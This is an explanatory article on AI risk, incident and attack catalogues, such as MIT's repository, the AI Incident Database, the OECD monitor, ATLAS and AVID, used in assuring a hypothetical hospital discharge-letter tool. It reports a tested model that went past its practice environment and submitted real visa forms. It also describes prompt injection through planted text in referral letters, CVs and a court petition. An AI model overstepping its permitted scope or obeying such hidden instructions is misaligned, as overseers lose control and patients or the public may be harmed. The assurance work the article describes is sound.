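# Catalogues of AI Risks and Failures in System Assurance

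## How records of past failures enter AI assurance

AI assurance means discovering, assessing and managing an AI system's risks throughout its life, so that people who depend on the system have grounds to trust it. Developers, buyers, independent laboratories and regulators all take part. Much of their work draws on catalogues, which are shared, structured collections of AI risks, failures, incidents or attack methods. Each record in a catalogue is called an entry. Some catalogues collect events. For example, the highest-numbered entry on the AI Incident Database's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, is 1697, about a former Californian police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman. Other catalogues list attack techniques, risks that experts foresee, or measures that reduce risk. Assurance teams use catalogues to choose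 which risks to examine and which tests to run first.

### What the team has to decide

Suppose a hospital is considering an AI tool that drafts discharge summaries. A discharge summary is a letter telling a patient's family doctor what was wrong, what the hospital did, which medicines the patient should now take and what follow-up the patient needs. The tool runs on a large language model, which is software trained on very large amounts of text to generate text. It reads the notes, drug charts and test results from the stay and writes a draft, which a clinician checks, corrects and signs. It cannot send a letter or change a prescription. The hospital expects 40,000 drafts a year, or about 110 a day. The hospital, tool and figures are illustrative.

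That description covers the tool's intended use (what it does, for whom and in what setting) and its exposure (how much the hospital will use it). The assurance team has to judge whether the tool is fit for that use. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, expresses this judgement as a claim that the evidence must support: within its defined scope, the system does its job without unacceptable risk, and will continue to do so for as long as it is in service.

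Each part of the claim matters to the hospital. Good results on ordinary ward letters are not evidence that the tool works on psychiatric reports, which are outside the claim's scope. The tool fails to meet the claim if correcting its drafts takes as long as writing the letters, even if it harms nobody. If the supplier replaces the underlying model next spring, some of this year's evidence may no longer apply.

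The word "unacceptable" is the most open to judgment. No system is free of risk, so the people responsible have to state their risk tolerance, the level of risk they will accept. Kapusta and colleagues do not prescribe a threshold. The team supplies the evidence and the argument, others accept or reject them, and reasonable people may disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Why start from other people's failures

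Before launch the tool has no history of its own, and the team cannot test everything. Kapusta and colleagues point out that small changes in an input can cause chaotic changes in a model's output, that usually no formal theory guarantees the model's behaviour, and that testers often cannot collect enough data to cover every foreseeable use. The team therefore has to choose where to look for problems. Past failures in other systems give the team easily obtained evidence of what can go wrong, including some problems that nobody on the team would have guessed.

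*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts, for example, an episode that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model under test was asked to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page did not load, the model found the real form on the State Department's public site and submitted it. The department received 20 unfinished visa applications this way, in May and August, and processed none of them. Few teams would have listed a practice page failing to load as a risk. With this record, anyone testing software that can act on the web can check whether the test environment blocks the live site.

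Shostack + Associates' *Lesson-learning workstream* describes a 2026 conference talk in which Adam Shostack and Adrian Sanabria argued that safety-minded industries all publish what went wrong in their accidents, and that the cybersecurity industry holds itself back by hiding its own failures.

Past failures are only a limited guide to the risks of a particular use. In *AI Assurance*, a paper from MITRE, the US non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, Robbins, Eris and colleagues (2024) doubt that anyone can usefully assure AI "in a general sense". Many organisations build on the same general-purpose models, and the general risks of such a model may already be well understood while its risks in one particular job are not. An entry about invented facts in chatbot answers gives the hospital a reason to look for invented facts in its letters, but the hospital still has to find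 out how often they occur there and whether a busy doctor would notice them.

### Five terms

Safety engineers, security specialists and lawyers describe the same problem in different words, and Kapusta and colleagues give this as one reason separate reviews miss risks that span more than one of them. Five terms therefore need fixed meanings. The example in the table is a patient admitted to hospital while taking an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots but makes bleeding more likely. The ward stopped the drug after a serious bleed.

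| Term | Meaning | In the discharge-summary tool |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A condition of a system or its setting that could lead to harm | The patient's record holds two medicine lists, one of them out of date, and the tool reads both |
| Failure mode | A specific way in which a system can fail to do what it should | The draft lists the stopped anticoagulant among the medicines to continue |
| Incident | An event in which an AI system played a part in harm or near harm | A doctor signs the draft, the patient goes back on the drug and bleeds again |
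| Risk | A possible harm, judged by how severe it would be and how likely it is | A second bleed, weighed by how bad it would be and how often such an error gets past the doctor |
| Vulnerability | A weakness that an attacker could exploit | The tool treats text in a scanned referral letter as instructions, so a planted line could put the drug back on the list |

If a pharmacist spots the error before the patient takes a tablet, the event still counts as an incident, because near harm qualifies. Kapusta and colleagues use a narrower term, "mishap", for events that end in harm. They take this term and their definitions of hazard and risk from a US military safety standard. The hazard created by the two lists may remain in the hospital's records for years without causing an incident. Unlike the vulnerability, it needs no attacker to cause one, although either could put the same wrong drug in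 the same letter.

### MITRE's four steps and where a catalogue feeds them

Robbins and colleagues divide assurance into four steps: discover the assurance needs, characterise and prioritise the risks, evaluate them, and manage them. A team goes through the steps before deployment and repeats them until it reaches the level of assurance it wants. It can also stop early, because the report from the first step proved useful by itself in MITRE's trials.

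Discovery begins with the system's scope, its intended use, its links to other systems and its foreseeable misuse, such as a tired doctor signing drafts without reading them. Robbins and colleagues list known issues with similar systems as one input to discovery, and a catalogue of events is the natural place to find them. The hospital's team might search for failures of software that summarises records, then turn each one into a question about its own tool.

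Unlike records of past failures, lists of needs can raise matters that have not yet caused an incident. *The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) reviews about 50 frameworks and reports and sorts its findings into 11 categories and 66 specific needs. One of these, support for redress and feedback, raises the question of how a patient at the hospital gets a wrong letter corrected.

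In the second step, the team roughly estimates each risk's severity and likelihood and compares them with the hospital's tolerance. Past incidents help more with severity than with likelihood, because an entry can show what happened when a wrong medicine list reached a patient but rarely includes how many letters went out correctly. Robbins and colleagues name authoritative resources, subject experts and preliminary tests as the usual sources of estimates. They also want the ranking to depend heavily on the system's purpose. On a general writing test, a draft might lose as many marks for an awkward sentence as for a missing follow-up appointment, but only the missing appointment endangers a patient.

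Evaluation replaces estimates with measurements where possible. For the hospital, that could mean testing the model on sample records, then connecting it to the records system, then watching clinicians check its drafts, and finally running it on a working ward. A catalogue can supply measures, datasets and test methods that others have already tried, as well as attack techniques to imitate in security tests. Early in development, the team may use a much simpler method, such as asking doctors to react to a paper mock-up, to find risks before spending money on measuring them.

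The last step is to decide what to do about each risk. The team may avoid it, reduce it, share it or transfer it to someone else. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* catalogues more than 2,200 measures from 47 frameworks. It codes each measure by the risk it addresses, who should carry it out and at what stage of a system's life, so a team can look up candidate remedies for a risk on its list. Many remedies are not technical. The hospital could train its doctors to check the medicine list first, or keep the tool off wards where patients' drugs change daily. After each change, the team has to assess the remaining risk again, because a fix can introduce new failure modes. In MITRE's pilot with a hospital robot, the assessment after the redesign identified 58 risks.

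Assurance also adds to the catalogues. Robbins and colleagues list reusable knowledge as one output of the process. In their division of roles, users report incidents after deployment, and standards bodies update risk databases with what is learned from operation. An entry about a wrong letter at one hospital can then be the starting point for another hospital's work.

The team writes and updates an assurance plan throughout all four steps. The plan records the system's risks, tests, controls and monitoring, and the team also uses it to assign work. Robbins and colleagues divide the plan into 13 parts in three groups, labelled PM, SC and LA.

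| Parts of the plan | Contents | When the team writes them | Illustrative line for the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process management (PM1–4) | Assurance activities; resources and timelines; who carries out and who approves each activity; the organisation's AI policies | Discovery | The chief pharmacist approves the medicine tests |
| System description and requirements (SC1–2) | The problem, the system, its uses and expected effects; testable requirements with reasons | Discovery | Every medicine in a draft matches the current drug chart |
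| Risk assessment (SC3) | Hazards and risks, with harm and likelihood in testable form | Begun in the second step, completed in evaluation, revised as the team manages risks | A stopped anticoagulant reappears: severe harm, likelihood unknown |
| Life-cycle protocols (LA1–6) | Record-keeping and communication; control of versions; control of changes; handling of issues and incident reports; monitoring; verification and validation tests | Risk management | A new model version triggers a fresh round of tests |

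Catalogue entries most clearly affect the risk assessment, but they also matter for the protocols. If another hospital reports a failure in a similar tool two years after launch, the issue-handling protocol should specify who reads the report, how soon, and whether the team needs to repeat any tests.

### The AI Assurance Knowledge Base

In 2024 MITRE described the AI Assurance Knowledge Base, a tool in its AI Assurance and Discovery Lab that would serve several of these steps at once. It was for people designing an investigation of a particular system. According to Robbins and colleagues, an investigator with a given goal, such as checking that summaries leave out nothing important, could find relevant metrics, datasets, methods and software tools, with pointers to similar past investigations. The material came from scientific publications, government work and commercial products. Investigators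 could search it by meaning instead of exact wording and have a language model summarise the results.

MITRE also planned to add anonymised incidents and remedies from the community around ATLAS, its public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. Combining incidents with metrics and datasets was attractive because a team could learn of a possible problem from an incident entry, then use a metric and dataset to measure whether it applied. But in one of MITRE's own pilots, the difficulty was that the designers had captured too little specialist knowledge, and Robbins and colleagues concede that a knowledge base is unlikely to hold a metric for every such concern.

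Little about the Knowledge Base has become public since. Slides that MITRE (2024) released that August still list it among the lab's capabilities, with use cases added to its contents. No public release is evident up to December 2026. MITRE's web page *AI Assurance* lists two tools for the lab, ATLAS and the AI model testing platform Dioptra. The lab may well use the Knowledge Base internally, but outsiders have no evident way to consult it.

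Shared assurance material appears to have been slow to accumulate. MITRE's interview protocol for finding risks relies on a store of completed cases, but *Risk Discovery Protocol for AI Assurance* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) calls that store "a future effort". Kapusta and colleagues (2025) likewise proposed a database of common AI hazards as future work. In a March 2026 report on pilots it had run with MITRE, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) found that biomedical researchers lacked shared playbooks, benchmarks and test methods and often built their own tools instead. It recommended a new laboratory to produce what was missing.

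The incident-sharing part of the plan has progressed much further. In October 2024 MITRE (2024) launched AI Incident Sharing, a scheme for attacks and accidents involving AI systems in operation. Anyone can submit an incident, and MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership of the trusted group that receives the anonymised data. The hospital company HCA Healthcare was one of the collaborators on the wider project. The scheme's designers at the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), a research body linked to MITRE, consider it particularly useful to share details of the affected AI components, the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was discovered. They based the record format on STIX, an existing standard for exchanging cyber threat information.

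ATLAS has grown quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report monthly releases, a first rapid-response report on an emerging incident, and a searchable knowledge graph that maps how the entries connect. The same phase of work added or updated more than 45 techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies. However, nearly all of this work concerns attackers, and the hospital's two medicine lists can cause harm without an attacker.

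More channels for sharing are planned. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, reports an industry alliance's plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, and Hoefer describes a US government process, still in design in October 2026, through which AI laboratories would flag incidents to federal officials. Neither would link known failures to tested ways of measuring them, so the hospital's team has to do that itself, using attack techniques from ATLAS, events from public incident databases, remedies from collections such as MIT's, and metrics and datasets from wherever researchers have published them.

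## Choosing a catalogue

No public catalogue holds everything the hospital's team needs, so the team has to decide which ones to search. It can start by checking what a single entry in each catalogue represents, since that determines which of the team's questions the catalogue can help with. Size is a poor guide because the catalogues count different things.

### What one entry stands for

Suppose the hospital's tool writes in a discharge letter that a patient takes illegal drugs, although nothing in the notes supports the claim. Three kinds of catalogue could have prepared the team for this error in different ways.

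Each entry in a list of possible risks describes a harm that somebody considers possible. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*, for example, has a heading for false or misleading information, which includes incorrect statements that an AI system generates inadvertently. The team can use the entries under that heading to ask whether the tool could invent a fact, even if no hospital has yet reported such a case.

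Each entry in a record of events describes something that reportedly happened. Incident 1695 in the AI Incident Database concerns Rebecca Green, an Australian patient who agreed to let an AI scribe (software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes) transcribe a first appointment with a urologist. The scribe reportedly added a false claim about psychedelic mushrooms to Green's medical record. The team learns from this entry that closely related software has already failed in this way, and that the error distressed a patient.

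An entry in a security catalogue usually describes a method of attack or a documented weakness. It helps the team work out how somebody could deliberately put the false claim into the letter, for instance by hiding an instruction in a document the tool reads.

| Kind of catalogue | One entry stands for | Question it helps to answer | Where it helps least |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of possible risks | A harm, or a source of harm, that somebody considers possible | What could go wrong with a system like this? | Showing whether the harm has ever occurred |
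| Record of events | A reported event | What has gone wrong already, and who suffered? | Estimating how often it happens |
| Security collection | An attack technique or a documented weakness | How could somebody make the system fail on purpose? | Finding failures that need no attacker |

The kinds of catalogue overlap because some lists of possible risks are based on real incidents. For example, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) added Stanley and Lettie's taxonomy for MITRE, drawn from 135 chatbot incidents, and Li and colleagues' taxonomy, drawn from 499 publicly reported generative AI incidents. A team that finds the same failure in a risk list and an incident database may therefore be counting the same evidence twice.

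### Lists of possible risks

The largest of these lists is MIT's. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorted them by cause and type of harm. They wanted to clear up inconsistent terms. In one framework, "privacy" refers to the risk that a model might leak personal details from its training data, and in another it means freedom from government surveillance. A team that reads only the headings could deal with one and believe it has dealt with both.

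The figure of 1,725 overstates the number of separate problems, because the repository includes both broad categories, such as "Privacy risks", and narrower ones, such as leaks of sensitive information, and because its source frameworks overlap. Few of the entries describe a system like the hospital's. Only 13 of the 74 documents deal specifically with large language models, and 27 never define the type of AI they mean. The team can use the repository to check that it has not forgotten a whole area of harm, but it has to work out for itself what each entry would mean on a ward.

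MIT's team published the first version in August 2024, with about 770 risk categories from 43 frameworks, and has released three more since. The newest version that the MIT AI Risk Initiative listed in August 2026 was from December 2025. Anyone can copy the whole database to a spreadsheet. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) presents a newer tool for exploring the risks together with the Initiative's data on incidents and governance documents.

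IBM's list, the AI Risk Atlas, is much shorter. The percentages that Ríos (2025) gives for each type of risk in *Mapping key risks in AI development* imply a total of 95 risks. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn and colleagues, 2025) explains that the atlas defines each risk, describes its possible consequences and groups it by where it originates, such as the training data or the model's output. The original version had four groups, and by August 2025 there was a fifth for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The atlas is open to everyone in IBM's product documentation as *AI risk atlas* (2025), and IBM has also linked some of the risks to benchmarks.

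The catalogue that Gipiškis and colleagues published in 2024 covers general-purpose AI, meaning models with many different uses. It lists sources of risk, such as a weakness in how a developer trains or tests a model, and describes measures for managing them. It is meant to help people who write safety standards, and it was released into the public domain so that others could copy its wording. For the hospital, it is most useful for questioning the supplier of the underlying model, because the hospital has no control over how that model was built.

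### How much one framework covers

A team that picks one good framework instead of searching all 74 would miss some types of AI risk. MIT's researchers divided AI risks into subdomains, such as overreliance or environmental harm, and checked which ones each framework mentioned. In 2024, the average framework covered 34% of the subdomains, and the leading ones covered at most 70%. MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, described this as a significant gap in the understanding of AI risk.

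The typical framework covers about as much in 2026 as it did in 2024. In Slattery and colleagues' 2026 data, the median framework covers 8 of 24 subdomains, or 33%. The narrowest covers one subdomain, and the broadest now covers 20, or 83%. The 2024 figure of 34% is an average and the 2026 figure is a median, so the small difference between them isn't meaningful.

Low coverage is often deliberate. Of the nine frameworks that MIT added in December 2025, one is about robots and other AI with a physical body, and another is about AI systems that do scientific research, so neither is meant to cover the whole field.

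The hospital also needs to know which subdomains a framework covers, because most of the 24 have little to do with discharge letters. Suppose the team decides that seven matter: unequal performance across groups of patients, privacy, security, false information, overreliance, lack of robustness and lack of transparency. A framework that covers eight subdomains, the median, could include all seven, while the broadest framework leaves out four subdomains, all of which could be on the hospital's list. A team that wants to rely on one framework should therefore check it against the team's own list and ignore the overall percentage.

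Another weakness of MIT's measure as a guide to quality is that it shows only whether a framework mentions a subdomain, so one vague sentence about privacy can count as much as a detailed analysis. The merged repository also lacks any risk that all 74 frameworks overlook. Newer risks are the most likely to be thinly covered. Only 7% of the frameworks, or about five, mention risks from several AI systems interacting. These risks would matter if the hospital later connected its tool to another one that books follow-up appointments.

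### Records of events

The AI Incident Database collects harms and near harms involving AI systems in use. According to its *About* page, the Responsible AI Collaborative was founded to develop the database, maintains it, and invites system architects and product developers to search it to avoid repeating past mistakes. Each incident has one number, however many news stories cover it. The highest number visible on the database's *Chatbot developers* page as of 27 November 2026 was 1783, which may differ slightly from the total number of incidents.

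Editors add incidents continually. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026), the lead editor, counts 148 added from May to July 2026. Newly added incidents are not always recent. One of the 148 concerns an alleged link between a surgical navigation system and a patient's stroke in 2023. Atherton also warns against inferring frequency from clusters of incidents. The same batch contains many from Kosovo because Atherton had decided to search the local press there.

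Anyone can download the complete database, but its long-term funding is less certain, which matters to a hospital that plans to consult it for years. In January 2026 the Collaborative announced a one-year trial partnership with safety and compliance organisations. The partnership's benefits include early and guaranteed access to incident data.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which is much larger and grows faster. It held about 19,533 entries on 2 December 2026, up from 18,935 on about 10 November, an increase of roughly 27 a day. At that rate it gains more entries in a week than the AI Incident Database gained in those three months. Software finds the entries in news coverage and classifies them every day.

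Many entries in the OECD's monitor describe events in which nobody has been harmed. Those dated 1 December 2026 include a former OpenAI researcher's warning that advanced AI could destroy the value of property and gold, a credit-rating agency's stress test, and a plan to put a data centre in orbit. The monitor labels these as hazards, a term it uses differently from safety engineers. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event that leads to actual harm, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. A wrong drug that a pharmacist catches in time could therefore be an incident in the AI Incident Database and a hazard in the OECD's monitor. A team that searches both has to allow for this difference, or it will filter out the near misses.

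The monitor suits policymakers who want to follow public attention. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the coverage into 14 themes, including health, and tracks how each theme's share changes. For the hospital, the monitor's main advantage is speed, because a new failure of medical software that reaches the news should appear there within days.

AIAAIC, an independent public-interest initiative, keeps an open spreadsheet of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. Its wider scope can help a hospital because it includes automated systems that are not AI, as well as disputes such as public objections to a system. Researchers also use its entries as data. For example, *Who is Responsible When AI Fails* (2025) derives a taxonomy of privacy and ethical incidents from them.

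### Security collections

MITRE organises ATLAS by tactics, which are an attacker's goals at each stage, and techniques, which are ways of achieving those goals. For example, the techniques under the tactic "Initial Access" are ways of getting into the system.

The collection has grown by about half in a year. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, 112 in total, and 33 case studies for the September 2025 release. A copy of the May 2026 data, *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), contains 101 techniques. By about August 2026, EC-Council, which trains and certifies security professionals, counted 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques, along with 57 case studies and 35 countermeasures. Cunningham and Dotter describe a new filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones, so a hospital with little time can leave the purely experimental attacks until later.

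The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), maintained by the US non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, focuses on evidence about particular software and models. *What's New in AVID*, by Majumdar, describes a 2026 rebuild that added 277 reports and limited new entries to general-purpose AI, the tools for building it and the applications that run on it. Older records remain as legacy entries. It also announces a schedule of one release every one to two weeks. The new scope suits the hospital's tool, which runs on a large language model, but a team assessing a narrow system, such as a model that only predicts falls, will find little new there.

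Some entries in AVID's *Database* are unusually close to tests. They contain results from garak, an automated scanner that sends a language model many hostile inputs and records how it responds. Several of the scans hide instructions in a report or CV that the model has to process, much as an attacker might hide them in a referral letter. The results apply only to the model that garak scanned, so the hospital would have to repeat the scan on its own model.

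### Why the list of known software flaws does not carry over

AI assurance teams sometimes wish for an equivalent of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the shared list of known security flaws in software. CVE is useful because it lets a team easily check whether a flaw affects its software. A record gives a flaw an identifier and names the affected product, usually with its versions. The team compares the record with an inventory of its own software and, if the product and version match, installs the corrected version or blocks the flaw another way.

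This works because the flaw is in the product. Every organisation that runs the affected version has it, although some are more exposed to attack than others. Many harms from AI cannot be traced to the product alone. Suppose two hospitals each use the same version of a model to produce 40,000 drafts a year, and one draft in 500 includes a drug that the ward has stopped. Each hospital then gets 80 wrong drafts a year. At one hospital, a pharmacist compares every draft with the drug chart and catches 95% of the errors, so four reach patients. At the other, nobody checks the drafts, and up to 80 errors reach patients. (All figures are illustrative.) A record listing this version as "affected" would apply to both hospitals, but would not show that the problem is much more serious at the second.

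A software supplier can usually correct a faulty line of code and publish a new version, but no equivalent correction would guarantee that a language model never repeats an old drug. The most effective remedy may be to have the pharmacist check the output. The output may also be harmless in other uses. For example, a model that shortens text by dropping minor details could be ideal for meeting notes but dangerous for a list of allergies.

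The idea has been hard to adapt for AVID. The database was designed to hold reports, which each document one occurrence, and vulnerabilities, which each describe a recurring failure mode. Majumdar explains that it will add no new vulnerabilities for now because the field has no broadly agreed definition of an AI vulnerability. Disputes arise even in conventional software, where hundreds of separate authorities issue CVE records. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* describes arguments over whether a given report deserves one.

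A shared list of flaws also depends on suppliers being willing to accept reports of them. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 suppliers and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting a flaw and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks related to AI.

CVE still applies to the ordinary software around a model. The first 58 reports that AVID numbered for 2026 all carry CVE identifiers. In one of them, hostile text given to an application called GPT Academic could make a plug-in run an attacker's code. Because that flaw is in a particular piece of software, anyone who uses the software can look it up. The hospital should ask its supplier which software libraries the tool contains and check them against CVE, but finding no listed flaws is no evidence that the letters are accurate.

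### The catalogues side by side

| Catalogue | Maintainer | Latest size | Updates | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | MIT AI Risk Initiative | 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks (March 2026) | Four versions, the latest in December 2025 | Free; whole database can be copied |
| IBM AI Risk Atlas | IBM | About 95 risks (August 2025) | Occasional; no timetable evident | Free web pages |
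| Catalogue of risk sources for general-purpose AI | Gipiškis and colleagues | A single document | Published in 2024 | Free; public domain |
| AI Incident Database | Responsible AI Collaborative | Incident numbers up to at least 1783 (27 November 2026) | Continual; 148 new incidents in May–July 2026 | Free search and full download |
| AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | OECD | About 19,533 incidents and hazards (2 December 2026) | Daily and automated | Free search |
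| AIAAIC Repository | AIAAIC | No late-2026 total evident | No timetable evident | Free spreadsheet that users can copy |
| MITRE ATLAS | MITRE | 170 techniques, probably with sub-techniques, and 57 case studies (about August 2026) | Monthly | Free website and data files |
| AI Vulnerability Database | AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance | 277 reports from the 2026 rebuild, plus later additions and older records | Every one to two weeks, as announced in 2026 | Free website and software toolkit |

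### Which catalogues to combine

A workable rule is to use one list of possible risks and one record of events for every system, and to add a security collection if outsiders can influence what the system reads or if the system can act by itself. The list helps the team remember areas of harm that have not yet made the news. The record shows how failures happen in practice, in more detail than a one-line description of a risk.

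The hospital's tool needs all three kinds of catalogue. Its limited powers restrict what an attacker could gain, but it reads scanned letters from outside the hospital, which could contain hidden instructions. Incident 1497 in Atherton's roundup concerns a petition to a Brazilian labour court that reportedly contained such an instruction, intended to manipulate an AI system called Galileu. If the tool read only notes typed by hospital staff, the team could give the security collection a lower priority, though an insider could still misuse the tool.

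Among the lists, MIT's repository is the best choice for the hospital because it is the broadest, and the team can search only the seven subdomains it selected. If time is short, a small team could reasonably read all of IBM's atlas and then check MIT's 24 subdomain headings for anything the atlas lacks. At one minute per entry, reading IBM's 95 risks takes a little over an hour and a half, while reading all of MIT's takes almost 29 hours.

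For events, the team should start with the AI Incident Database, which is small enough to search carefully and already contains the medical scribe case. The OECD's monitor is a useful second source for recent health care news. The team could add AIAAIC if it wants failures of older hospital software that involved automation but no AI. For security, the team should start with ATLAS, because the hospital needs to know about methods of attack before it looks for results on particular models. AVID becomes more useful once the supplier has said which model and software libraries the tool uses.

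The team should record the version of each catalogue and the date of the search in the assurance plan. ATLAS may have new techniques a month later, but a second search of MIT's repository will find nothing new until its maintainers release another version.

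## How an entry is structured and classified

A catalogue entry combines source material, such as a news story or a passage from a research paper, with labels that editors, researchers or software added later. The labels let the hospital's team filter thousands of entries in minutes. But labels are judgements, and careful people often label the same event differently, so the team needs to know who or what chose a label before relying on it.

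### What an entry contains

Each risk entry in MIT's repository is one row of a spreadsheet. The row lists the source document, the document's name for the risk, and its description of the risk, quoted with a page number. It also lists the codes that MIT's researchers chose for the risk's cause and its domain (the area of harm). The team can use the quotation and page number to check a code against the original wording, which is sometimes too vague to support a definite code. For example, one source warns that the complex software tools for developing language models could threaten the models themselves. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, which explains the codes, says the cause is coded as "other" because either people or AI might exploit the tools.

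The AI Incident Database separates an incident (the event) from the reports about it. Its *Incident 827* concerns Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system. Engineers and researchers allege that Whisper makes up passages when it transcribes recordings such as medical consultations, sometimes including imaginary treatments.

| Field | Incident 827 | What the hospital should notice |
|---|---|---|
| Incident date | 26 October 2024 | This is when the press covered the problem, not when a patient came to harm |
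| Reports | One, from the Associated Press | The entry depends on a single news story |
| Alleged developer and deployer | OpenAI for both | Hospitals used the tool, but the entry names none |
| Allegedly harmed parties | Patients and medical practitioners who rely on Whisper | These are groups, not identified people |
| Applied taxonomies | MIT | Nobody has coded the entry under the database's other two taxonomies |
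| Variants | None | Similar cases may exist that nobody has added |
| Similar incidents | A Wikipedia bot loop, violent image captions, surgical robot faults | Software chose these by comparing text |

The list of three similar incidents is a poor guide here because it omits the AI Incident Database's *Incident 732*, which also concerns text that Whisper invented.

The "variants" field records repeats of a known incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that a variant has the same causes as the known incident, involves the same system and produces similar harm. A variant doesn't need outside news coverage, so if another hospital found an invented treatment in a Whisper transcript, it could add the case under Incident 827.

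Other databases organise their entries differently. Each entry in the OECD's monitor has an AI-written summary and a short explanation of why the monitor classed the story as an incident or hazard. For example, the OECD's *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026) summarises an auditor general's finding that most of the medical transcription tools approved for the province's doctors produced inaccurate, incomplete or invented notes. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) criticises the lack of a common taxonomy and the large differences in detail between databases. Because of these differences, the hospital cannot simply combine two databases in one spreadsheet and filter both by the same column.

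An attack entry in ATLAS describes a technique and links it to the tactic, or attacker's goal, that it serves. One technique is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that a language model will read. A sub-technique covers instructions that reach the model indirectly, such as a line planted in a scanned referral letter. Case studies break an attack into ordered steps, each with its own tactic and technique, so the team can ask where the hospital's controls would have stopped it. Mitigations are separate entries that list the techniques they counter.

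Incident entries have no such links to remedies. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) have begun to address this in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* with a taxonomy of responses to incidents. They collected 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, used a language model to extract the actions people took afterwards, and classified 6,893 entries into 32 subcategories. The labels include restrictions, lawsuits and denials as well as technical fixes. Because the labels cover only what the media reported, a team could use them to find possible remedies but not to learn whether a remedy worked.

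### MIT's labels for cause and domain

MIT's causal taxonomy has three parts. "Entity" records whether AI, a human or something else was the main cause. "Intent" records whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal. "Timing" records whether the risk arose before or after deployment. MIT's researchers designed the taxonomy for risk entries, and software now also applies it to incidents.

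The three parts are not equally useful as filters. The AI Incident Database's taxonomy page counts 988 classified incidents, of which 958 happened after deployment, so filtering by timing removes almost nothing. Intent divides the incidents much more evenly, with 560 unintentional and 416 intentional. The hospital could select "AI" and "unintentional" to find ordinary malfunctions without reading hundreds of scams and deepfakes. To find attacks like the planted line in a referral letter, it would select "human" and "intentional".

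The domain taxonomy sorts risks and incidents by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The database's description of the taxonomy lists only 23 subdomains, because MIT later added the one on interactions between several AI systems.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
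| 2. Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| 3. Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy |
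| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Centralisation of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; several AI systems interacting |

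The software assigns each incident only one subdomain, even if several fit. For example, if a doctor signs a discharge letter in which an AI tool has invented a drug, the incident could be classified as false information, overreliance or lack of robustness. Domains 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 account for 948 of the 988 incidents, which leaves about 40 for domains 5 and 6 together. A team that filters for overreliance will therefore find few incidents, although many of those under misinformation probably also involved someone who trusted the output too much.

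### CSET's labels for harm

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, developed a taxonomy that focuses on who or what was harmed. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), which sets out the underlying framework, requires four elements for an event to count as AI harm: an entity, such as a person or company, that experienced actual or potential harm; the harm itself; an AI system; and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The link exists only if the harm would not have happened had the AI been absent or behaved differently. For example, a driverless metro train that used AI hit a wall in Delhi in 2017, but the crash was not AI harm because it happened after staff failed to apply the train's brakes following maintenance.

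Hoffmann and Frase also separate tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, such as discrimination. For tangible harm, CSET's taxonomy distinguishes three situations. For example, a self-driving car might fail to recognise a red light. If it hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss. If the junction is empty, it is a harm issue, because the same fault could plausibly injure somebody later.

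A near miss in this sense requires luck, randomness or an unusual intervention. If a pharmacist at the hospital happens to spot a wrong drug in a letter, what would have been a harm event becomes a near miss. If the pharmacist routinely checks every letter, the same catch is arguably just a harm issue, since the safeguard worked as planned. A team that searches only for events and near misses could therefore overlook evidence about which safeguards work.

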